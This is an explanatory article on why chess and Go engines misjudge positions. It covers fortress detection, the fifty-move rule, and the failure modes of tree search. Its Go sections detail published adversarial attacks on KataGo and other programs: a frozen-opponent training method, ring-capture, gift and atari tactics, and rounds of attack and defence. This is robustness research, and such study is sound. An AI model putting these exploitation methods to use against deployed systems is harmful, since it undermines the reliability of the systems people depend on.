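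Both runs used the same evaluation, so it cannot explain the difference. By default, once an engine has a good candidate move, it checks only whether any other move is better, without working out an exact score for each. It also usually searches unpromising moves less deeply, which, unlike alpha–beta pruning, can change the result. A pawn sacrifice looks bad at first, so when Rybka reported a search depth of 30 plies, it had probably searched this one much less deeply.

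With exact scoring, the sacrifice began with a lower score than the alternatives, but its score kept rising between 2 and 10 plies while theirs stayed level. Guid and Bratko therefore suggest a second step for the detector. When the scores of all the favoured moves are level, the program should score every legal move exactly and look more closely at any whose score is rising, even if it is still low. A 12-ply search with exact scoring took less than ten seconds on their computer, but deeper searches took far longer, and Guid and Bratko thought the method would often be too slow for tournament play.

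The engine could find the win in this position once it spent its time on the right move. In the queen-against-bishop fortress, it could search every move to 20 plies and still get the wrong score, because it misjudges all the positions at the end of the search in the same way.

### Waiting for the fifty-move rule

Under the fifty-move rule, a program can correctly score a position as 0, a draw, without using its evaluation function once a hundred plies have passed without a capture or a pawn move. In Penrose's position Black has no pawn moves and nothing to capture, so careful play by White always leads to that draw. But a search that starts with the count at zero has to look a hundred plies ahead to find it, and Houdini reached only 34.

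The fifty-move draw gets closer as the game goes on. After forty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, it is only twenty plies away, and the engine's score drops sharply. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this with Stockfish in a locked position where White has extra rooks that cannot do anything. Stockfish scored White as clearly winning until enough moves had been played for its search to reach the draw.

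An engine can find the draw sooner if few quiet moves are available. When ChessBase removed two of Penrose's three bishops, Fritz 13 found the draw in seconds, but with only one removed, it failed to do so in a reasonable time. With a single bishop, quiet moves can reach only about 2,600 positions. Engines store the positions they have examined, so Fritz could probably follow these lines to the limit without much new work.

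Some programmers have tried to bring the draw forward. OneTrickPony, in *Idea for recognizing fortress/encouraging progress*, a thread on a computer chess forum, proposed shrinking the evaluation with every quiet move:

new score = old score × (D − n)/D

where n is the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move and D is about 25 to 30. Suppose that shuffling pieces scores +0.6 and a pawn push that opens the position scores +0.4. With D = 30, ten quiet moves reduce the first score to +0.4, and after that the pawn push looks better.

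In the example that prompted the idea, Black had far more material, but it was stuck behind a locked pawn wall, and Black could win only by giving up the queen to break through. Houdini scored the sacrifice as a 12-pawn lead and waiting as a 21-pawn lead, so it never played the sacrifice.

Other programmers in the thread raised objections. Uri Blass pointed out that many endings take more than 30 moves to win without a capture or a pawn move, and thought that these were more common than real fortresses. A stored score may also be wrong if it depends on how many quiet moves came before, because an engine saves time by reusing a position's score when a different order of moves reaches the same position.

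H. G. Muller, who has written several engines, found that making them take the fifty-move count into account generally weakened them. As the limit approached, they gave up material to restart the count, and often turned a draw into a loss. Muller also thought that the approaching limit usually affects play too late to help the stronger side, because few players are far enough ahead to give up a queen to reopen the board. His engine Joker instead gave pawn moves a larger bonus once 50 plies had passed without progress. Another programmer's engine played worse when he tried this.

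Penrose's position has seventeen pieces and the simple bishop fortress has nine, both too many for the complete tablebases. An engine can use a tablebase in such positions only if its search reaches one with few enough pieces, and a locked fortress allows hardly any captures. To get there, the stronger side would often have to give away the extra material that makes the engine score the position as a win.

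### Neural networks that recognise some fortresses

A neural network could in principle learn to recognise a fortress from the arrangement of the pieces, without searching. In 2021 the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several of Leela's networks on a collection of fortresses and variations with pieces added or removed. As Zahavy and colleagues describe the study, even the best network did not solve every position with a million visits. Leela often explored the right move too little. Results improved when Steingrimsson considered several of its top moves instead of one and guided it through the stages of the position. In other cases Leela chose the right move but misjudged the position. He concluded that Leela had trouble generalising to such puzzles.

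Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind assembled a similar set of 53 positions. It includes two by Penrose, some of the fortresses from Guid and Bratko's paper, and many variations. An engine gets a position right if its score after searching is close to the correct result. The table shows the share of positions that each of three engines got right with 2 and 20 minutes per position. Crystal is a version of Stockfish with added fortress detection and more cautious pruning.

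| Engine | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |

On the same set of positions, ten times as much search barely helped Stockfish 8, which did not yet use a neural network, but removed a quarter of Stockfish 15's errors. The engine Crystal did almost as well in 2 minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20.

The team also retrained AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, in a reduced form. With a million visits per position, it solved 3.64% of the puzzles. The researchers then trained it again, starting half of its practice games from the puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. With the same amount of search, it solved 96.23%. After further changes, which included starting some of those games with the fifty-move count already well advanced, it solved every puzzle.

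Training helped the program solve close variations of the positions it had practised, but not much else. When it trained on 36 randomly chosen positions from the set, it solved 15 of the other 17, many of them variations of positions it had practised. When the team held back Penrose's best-known position and all its variations, the program solved 2 of 17.

Recent Leela networks recognise some fortresses that arise in ordinary play. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a computer tournament game in which Leela, using a network they had trained, built a fortress in a lost position and drew against Stockfish. At one point Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored itself 7 pawns ahead. Its score stayed above +3, a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves, so the fifty-move count must have restarted at least once. A larger network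 they trained, used without search, gave the position a 76.3% chance of a draw and put 92.8% of its move probability on the only move that holds the draw.

Monroe and Chalmers chose this game to illustrate their network's strengths, so it is not evidence of how often Leela gets fortresses right. The LessWrong post reports that Leela did no better than Stockfish on the post's locked position with the useless rooks. Such positions are rare in real games, and Leela learns from games against itself.

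### Fixes that cost playing strength

Code that recognises fortresses may not improve an engine's overall results enough to be accepted. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games between the old and new versions. Suppose that recognising a fortress gains half a point in one game in a thousand. That adds an average of 0.0005 points per game, or about a third of a point on the Elo rating scale. If half the games are draws, confirming so small a gain takes roughly two million games. If the new code also slows the search slightly, the engine may lose more points than it gains.

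In another forum thread, *Endgame fortress handling*, Tsvetkov proposed accepting such a loss. Under his rule, an engine would declare a draw in late endgames when one side is more than three pawns ahead and its score has not improved by more than half a pawn in ten moves. He guessed that this might lower an engine's rating by a quarter to half an Elo point but would make engines look less foolish. Another member recalled a Stockfish patch that gradually reduced the score after 30 moves without progress. Tsvetkov replied that the patch had failed its tests, and thought this was because it also applied to middlegames, where a pawn move may still open the position.

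Muller replied that an engine should not need twenty plies to recognise Tsvetkov's examples. It could look for signs such as a trapped king or a long chain of interlocked pawns, and examine the position more closely only when it finds one. Tsvetkov thought there were too many types of fortress to describe this way. But his own rule also depends on someone knowing which level scores mean a draw, and he later admitted that the queen might be able to break into one of the fortresses he had posted.

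Stockfish's developers have tried to improve fortress handling in the newest versions without making the engine weaker. Version 18, released in January 2026, has a new evaluation network and gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 in tests, according to Stockfish's release note. Chess Analysis, a chess website, credits better detection of stalemates and fortresses to a feature called correction history, which records how far the evaluation differed from the results of deeper search in similar positions and adjusts later evaluations to match. This can help once some lines reach a stalemate or another forced draw, but if every deeper search returns the same inflated score, there is no difference to record. Version 19, also from 2026, added up to 44 more points. Both gains were measured over whole games, in which fortresses are too rare to affect the rating much.

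## How do weak players beat Go programs that examine millions of positions?

Even a rare mistake matters a lot if an opponent can cause it in every game. Researchers have trained programs to cause such mistakes in KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The best known of these programs loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo in nearly every game at normal search budgets and in most games when KataGo makes ten million visits per move.

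### How to capture a ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and each side scores the points it occupies and the empty points it alone surrounds.

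Sometimes a group forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. If the opponent also surrounds the ring from the outside, each side is trying to capture the other first. Suppose Black owns the ring and needs three more moves to capture the white stones inside it, while White needs eight to capture the ring. Black can safely play elsewhere until White has made five of those moves, because each side then needs three more and it is Black's turn. If Black waits until White has made a sixth, White can capture the ring first.

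*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary, a program trained to exploit one opponent's weaknesses, that beats the Go program KataGo. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring around a small group of its stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could win by capturing the inner stones in time, but its network rates the ring as safe, so it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the adversary captures the ring, too late to save it.

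### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, while the adversary learned by playing against a copy of KataGo whose network did not change during training. The adversary trained only on its own moves from these games, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The adversary also uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it predicts its opponent's replies differently. An ordinary Go program predicts them with its own network. The adversary's network would have predicted KataGo's replies poorly, because it was almost untrained at first and plays quite unlike KataGo. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in the search tree, the adversary therefore queries KataGo's network and picks a reply according to the probabilities it returns. This requires a copy of KataGo that the attacker can run, but no access to the numbers inside the network.

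Wang and colleagues first trained their adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo playing without search, because an adversary that loses every game has little to learn from. Each time it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version. After the latest version, they began to raise KataGo's search budget, eventually to 131,072 visits per move.

The method first produced a much simpler trick. The adversary left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, the stray stones cost KataGo the territory and the game. The trick worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but in only 15% when KataGo searched with eight visits per move. The researchers blocked it completely with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still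 change the result. When they trained an adversary against this version, it learned the ring attack.

The ring adversary took 2,223 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor, which the researchers estimated was about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, raised the estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to 10%.

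### What ten million visits buy

The table shows how often the ring adversary beat KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary made 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

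More search reduces the error, but very slowly. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to ten million, which is more than eleven doublings, removes about a quarter of its losses. In Haque's four-piece chess endings, a single doubling removed almost two thirds of the strong network's remaining mistakes.

The last two figures are rough because each comes from 50 games. The true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91% and from 58 to 84%, so the drop between one million and ten million visits may be chance. The drop from 97.3% is too large to be chance. The test at ten million visits also ran 1,024 searches in parallel on the same tree, which makes each visit somewhat less useful, so the result may understate how much a search of that size can help.

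KataGo can also improve more than its loss rate suggests, because a single failure is enough to lose a game. Suppose that each game gave the adversary three independent chances to win. A loss rate of 97.3% would then mean that KataGo failed at 70% of them, and a loss rate of 72% that it failed at about 35%, so the extra search would have halved the underlying error. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more. They called search "a valid tool for improving robustness" but concluded that it would not make a program fully robust on its own.

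Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and more may have made it slightly worse. So it was evidently not winning by looking further ahead than KataGo.

### A strategy that people can copy

The ring adversary plays bad Go. It lost to human amateurs, and when the researchers put it on a public Go server for a month, novices beat it too. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Rating systems such as Elo assign each player a single number, so they cannot represent this cycle.

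People can use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games on a public server against a highly ranked KataGo program run by someone else. Pelrine won even after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each made 100,000 visits per move.

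The original adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all twenty of its games against four leading professionals. Since an amateur can beat the adversary, even these rates are evidence of a weakness. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies, and the other programs often played differently. Human players adapted better and also used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. The weakness is therefore not limited to one network, though all these programs have similar designs and learned in similar ways.

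### Adding rings to the training games

Self-play rarely produces large rings, so one remedy is to add them to the training games. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using positions with a ring attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the newest network, even though KataGo used only 32 search visits per move.

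Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the improved networks. After additional training that used about half as much computation as the original attack, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues followed this contest for another year. They trained one adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary against the May network. It built longer and larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training it, including the earlier adversary it started from,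 took 9% as much computation as training KataGo.

KataGo had learned to handle the rings in its training games but not rings in general. A human who understands one of these attacks can defend against all of them by capturing the stones inside before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo made the mistake again when the ring was longer or the shape inside it was different.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

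KataGo's developer devoted only a few tenths of a percent of the training games to rings, to avoid weakening the program's normal play. Tseng and colleagues started from the 2022 network and had KataGo play 18% of its training games against the current adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle until KataGo had been through nine rounds of defence.

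After each round, KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against, and all the earlier ones, when it used at least 16 visits per move. But it seldom won every game, even though these opponents were weak. After the ninth round, the researchers trained the adversary once more, and it won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The nine rounds of defence took 282 processor-days, while the nine attacks took 5,114, about eighteen times as much. Because a program can learn to stop a known attack with relatively little computation, Tseng and colleagues think that it might become robust if it could train against a large enough variety of attacks. Finding that variety takes much more computation. For now the attacker has the advantage, because they can study the finished program and need only one attack that still works.

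The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary games. The original 2022 network beat the nine-round version in 66% of games when each used 4,096 visits.

### Changing the network

Before the change of design described below, all the programs known to have the weakness probably used convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly passes information between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested in a 2023 comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo had learned to judge groups by passing simple messages about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, these messages could travel all the way round, causing the network to count the same liberties twice. Large rings almost never decide games between humans, so a method that fails on them still gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general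 idea.

The attack also works against a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it ought to do better if the convolutional design were the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it was about as strong as a top professional, and it won two of three games against human professionals. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings, and Pelrine beat it by hand at the same number of visits.

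Even the original adversary, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and persisted as it became stronger, so the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how rings differ from other groups. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack.

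The researchers also built a ring on a small board of 11 by 11 points, in a position that Black wins. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, correctly favouring Black. The error was tied to the ring, not to the size or complexity of the position. At 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position correctly, estimating White's chance at 6.5%. On a full board, however, the program has to recognise the danger while there is still time to escape, which can be many moves before the capture.

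Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result for a mixed network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on a million human games. Both played the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained rings, 30 times each. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games, and the mixed network lost 23.91%.

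The mixed network clearly evaluates these rings better. But Ju and colleagues did not train an adversary against their network, so they tested its resistance to an old attack, not to an attacker who adapts. KataGo also learned to beat the original adversary, but then lost to new ones.

### Attacks that fade with more search

Some of the newer attacks stop working when KataGo searches more. The table shows the results of Tseng and colleagues. A dash means they give no exact figure. The last column compares the adversary's total training with that of the program it attacked.

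| Program attacked | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final-round ring | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
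| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The transformer's figure is so high because the transformer had little training and most of the adversary's total came from the earlier attack on KataGo.

The gift attack relies on a rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position and involves no ring. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones, and would normally capture one in return. But the adversary has arranged the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position, so the rule forbids it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the exchange also brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. Even without the rule, KataGo would gain nothing from offering the stones. The attack succeeds much less often once KataGo makes more than 1,024 visits.

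Pelrine could carry out the gift attack by hand when KataGo made a single visit per move, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to choose the losing move, but not enough to find the reply that punishes it. That reply always comes within a few moves, so the mistake resembles the horizon effects that deeper search removed from chess programs. In the ring attacks, KataGo's decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, and an attacker can delay the capture to defeat a larger search.

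The atari attack uses an unusual kind of ring. A group is in atari when it has only one liberty left. The adversary leaves many of its stones in atari while KataGo builds a ring held together by bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones facing each other across two empty points. A bamboo joint is normally secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner takes the other. The adversary then threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo defends it in the usual way, which uses up a vital liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones in atari.

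KataGo also loses a ring in the stalling attack, in which the adversary opens the game by passing, so the shape of the captured group does not determine whether an attack still works against more search. The search budget used in training does not determine it either. The adversaries behind the larger ring, final-round ring, gift, atari and stalling attacks never trained against more than 1,024 visits, but the first two attacks still worked at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the amount of training and the adversary's starting point may matter, but neither explains every case.

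The gift, atari and stalling adversaries, whose attacks faded, made 600 visits to KataGo's 512. This extra search doesn't fully explain their wins, because they still won between 13 and 29% of games when they did no search at all.

As a baseline for judging how well search protects a program, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly KataGo began to beat a copy of itself as they increased its search and kept the copy's fixed. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest ring adversaries than to beat the copy, although the copy is a far better Go player.

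### KataGo since 2024

These win rates describe networks from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has changed since. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger type of network that KataGo's website announced in May 2024, because doing so would have required changes to their software. In the summer of 2026, the project released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play with the same amount of search and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It gives no results against ring attacks.

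The 2026 networks may well be harder to attack than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, which was trained without special positions. Their experiment shows only that a transformer trained by ordinary self-play can have the same weakness. To measure how robust the 2026 networks are, researchers would have to train a new adversary against them, because the old adversaries had already stopped working against networks that were still vulnerable.

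Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo in July 2026, but under very different conditions (PC Gamer, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*). Shin got a two-stone head start in each game, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4.5 points, after choosing an opening that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. The match measured how large a head start the best human needs against KataGo in ordinary play. Pelrine had won with the ring attack after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

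## Why does tree search not correct the network that guides it?

Even ten million visits per move don't reliably protect KataGo from the ring attack. KataGo's search uses its network both to choose which moves to examine and to judge the resulting positions. An error in the network can therefore keep the search from examining the moves that would expose the error, or make the search misjudge the positions those moves lead to.

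### One visit, step by step

On each visit, Monte Carlo tree search selects a path to a new position, adds that position to the tree, evaluates it, and updates the averages along the path with the resulting value. If the game is over at the new position, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. It switches the point of view at each ply as it updates the averages, because a value of 0.8 for one player is a value of 0.2 for the other.

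To select the path, the program follows the move with the highest score at each position, where

score = Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n)

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is its prior, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the number of visits to the position it is played from. The programmer sets the constant c, which controls how much of the search goes to moves other than the current favourite. An untried move has no average yet, so the program gives it a starting value.

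The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has visited relatively little. A move's bonus grows as the search visits other moves and shrinks each time it visits that one. Because the bonus is proportional to the prior, the search spends little time on moves to which the network gives a low probability. A Go program needs this because a player can have more than 300 legal moves, most of them pointless.

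### Seven million visits for a first look

Suppose that c is 1.5 and the favourite move has an average of 0.9. Another move has a prior of 0.0001 and a starting value of 0.5. The favourite gets all the visits at first, so its own bonus soon shrinks to almost nothing. The neglected move gets its first visit when

0.5 + 1.5 × 0.0001 × √N = 0.9

which gives √N ≈ 2,667 and N ≈ 7.1 million. The table repeats the calculation for other priors, with the favourite holding the rest of the probability and its small bonus included.

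| Prior of the neglected move | Search before its first visit |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 20 visits |
| 1% | about 900 visits |
| 0.1% | about 73,000 visits |
| 0.01% | about 7.1 million visits |

For small priors, dividing the prior by ten multiplies the wait by about a hundred. If the starting value were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the last figure would fall to about 1.8 million. These figures count only visits to the position where the move is available, so the whole search has to be larger if that position is several plies into the tree.

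Suppose the neglected move actually wins. After its first visit, the search depends on how the network evaluates the new position. If the network returns 0.95, the move immediately has the best average and attracts most of the following visits, but a program that plays the most-visited move would still need about seven million more visits before choosing it. If the network returns 0.5, the move gets its second visit only when N reaches about 28 million, because the first visit halved its bonus. If the network returns 0.1, the second visit comes at about 114 million.

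A bad prior and a bad evaluation are likely to occur together because of how these programs learn. KataGo trains its priors to match the results of its own searches, as Wang and colleagues explain, and its evaluations to predict who wins its games against itself. If the search ignores a strong move, training keeps the move's prior low. The program then rarely plays the move, so the network trains on few of the positions that follow and has little chance to learn their value. Both outputs also come from the same network, so an error about some shape on the board can affect both.

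Wang and colleagues found signs of such a misunderstanding inside KataGo. They compared the network's internal activity on a board with a ring to its activity on the same board with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity patterns were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. More search runs the same calculations on more positions.

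Search can correct a network that makes only one of the two errors. If the prior for a good move is somewhat too low but the evaluation is right, the first visit reveals that the move is good. If the evaluation is wrong but the priors favor the right line, the search may soon reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, as Leela's did in one pawn ending.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Lee lost the first three games and was behind in the fourth when he placed a stone in the middle of the board at move 78. Google, DeepMind's parent company, said the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, the same as the prior in the example. AlphaGo's search settings differed from the example's, but it had probably searched the move little or not at all when choosing its own earlier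 moves.

The low prior explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for move 78, but not why it answered badly, because once Lee had played the move, every visit of the search started from a position that included it. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79. Its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning then, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87, so AlphaGo also misjudged the position after move 78. Aja Huang, a member of the team, later explained that the policy network, which supplies the priors, had not guided the search to the right continuation.

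The team knew that AlphaGo had such gaps. David Silver, its lead researcher, later recalled that in about one game in five the program misunderstood the position, sometimes for tens of moves, which the team called a delusion. He had predicted a 4–1 result on that basis. In the fifth game the team thought AlphaGo had another delusion, but AlphaGo's estimate turned out to be right and it won. After the fourth game, Silver said in remarks published by the news site beSUCCESS that it is hard to predict where the holes in AlphaGo's knowledge will be because it learns from self-play.

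Later programs handled this position correctly. According to a report relayed by Go forum member wineandgolover in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Huang told an audience in June 2016 that AlphaGo now found the right reply. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after move 78. Better networks probably explain this, but neither account compares old and new networks using the same amount of search.

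### A horizon problem or a gap in the training games?

People disagreed about what KataGo's search was missing in the later attacks. In a 2024 forum discussion, the writer Gwern suggested that the gift and atari attacks looked like a horizon problem. On this account, the attacker delays the collapse so that it is too many moves away for the network to recognise. The network may then rate the critical line so low that the search finds the collapse only after an extremely large number of visits.

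KataGo's developer, David Wu, replied that the gift attack did not involve a horizon effect. The punishment comes only two or three moves later, and both the priors and the evaluation miss it. Wu found that the network's output for these positions did not change when he changed the rule on repeated positions, although that rule decides who wins. The exact form of the rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, where they are harmless. Wu's best guess was that the network had learned to treat these shapes as always harmless.

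Wu described the atari attack as another ring attack. There are a huge number of kinds of fights around a ring, depending on the size of the ring, the space inside it, the liberties of each group and other factors. Self-play produces too few of these fights for KataGo to learn how they work. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting flaws more or less by chance and then specialises in them.

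Wu had already published some evidence for this in his comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He ran three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on test positions with rings, and all three got the priors and evaluations badly wrong. In many positions, breaking the ring removed KataGo's error even when the stones inside remained surrounded. Two months after ring positions entered KataGo's training games, its priors and evaluations had changed greatly in many such cases and were still improving.

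The two accounts predict different responses to extra search. When the network rates all moves as equally good, the selection rule divides visits roughly in proportion to the priors. A line that depends on three moves with priors of 10% each then gets about one visit in a thousand, and a line that depends on ten such moves gets about one in ten billion.

A blind spot of two or three moves should therefore disappear with an ordinary amount of search, and the gift attack does fade above about a thousand visits. If the collapse is many moves away, as Gwern suggested, the error should last much longer, and each unlikely move the attacker adds should multiply the search needed to find the collapse. But the estimate should become correct once the collapse is only a few plies away.

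According to Wu's account of the rings, the network can misjudge the position right up to the capture. Extra visits help only when the search follows a line past the capture or reaches a position the network evaluates correctly. The amount of search needed would vary between ring fights, so the adversary's win rate should fall gradually as visits increase, and it did.

The win rates alone don't settle the question, because a gradual fall could also come from collapses at different distances. KataGo's estimates are better evidence. Even with 4,096 visits, its estimate often collapses just one move before it loses the ring, although the capture is well within the depth such a search can reach. That favours Wu's explanation for the ring attacks, and his test of the repetition rule favours it for the gift attack. Running the network on each position along a losing line would show more exactly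 where its evaluation becomes correct.

### Traps a few plies deep

Monte Carlo tree search can also miss short wins for reasons unrelated to a neural network. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied this in chess with UCT, a version that uses no priors. Its exploration bonus, c·√(log N/n), is infinite for an untried move, so every move gets a visit early on.

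A level-k trap is a move after which the opponent can force a win within k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies always finds it. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, roughly 12% of the positions after 47 plies contained a trap of level 5 or less. Such traps are much rarer in Go, where events in one small area seldom end a game suddenly.

The table shows the values UCT gave to moves in four chess positions, one for each level of trap. Values run from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a trap should score −1.

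| Level of trap | UCT's best move | Best move by 7-ply minimax | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap below the other two moves each time, but only by tiny margins at levels 5 and 7. To check whether UCT had explored the trap too little, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search from the position after the losing move, so that every visit went there. The value for the level-3 trap quickly fell to −1. For levels 5 and 7, it generally stayed above −0.15, even when UCT examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed to find the win. In some level-7 runs, UCT found the win after examining about five times as many positions as minimax.

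One reason is that the search averages the values of the opponent's replies. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, where one wins at once and 29 lead to even positions. On the 0-to-1 scale, minimax scores the position as 0. After one visit to each reply, the average is still 0.48, and it falls only as the search returns to the winning reply. In a deeper trap, each of the opponent's winning moves is similarly averaged with weaker ones at first. UCT also searched too deeply, with nearly 70% of its visits in the level-5 trap going beyond the five plies that mattered.

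A good network reduces this problem by giving the winning replies high priors. Leela needed only a small search to avoid short-range mistakes in endgames. Short traps remain dangerous when the network gives the refutation a low prior, as in the gift attack.

### When extra visits lead to a worse move

A larger c would make the search try neglected moves sooner. In the earlier example, raising c from 1.5 to 15 brings the first visit forward from 7.1 million to about 90,000. But a search that explores more also includes more bad moves in its averages, which can make its choices worse as the budget grows.

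*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) demonstrated this with artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. In a winning position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move loses with a probability called the critical rate. When the critical rate is 1, a winning player always has exactly one correct move.

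In this example of such a game, every position has two moves, and the player whose turn it is has a winning position. The table shows the share of positions below each move that are winning for that player.

| Plies after the move | Below the correct move | Below the wrong move | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
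| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 |

The difference between the two moves halves with every ply. If the search examines the tree evenly, most of its visits go to the deepest levels, where the moves look almost the same. Even if every evaluation is perfect, their averages then converge until chance differences in which positions the search has reached can determine which move it chooses.

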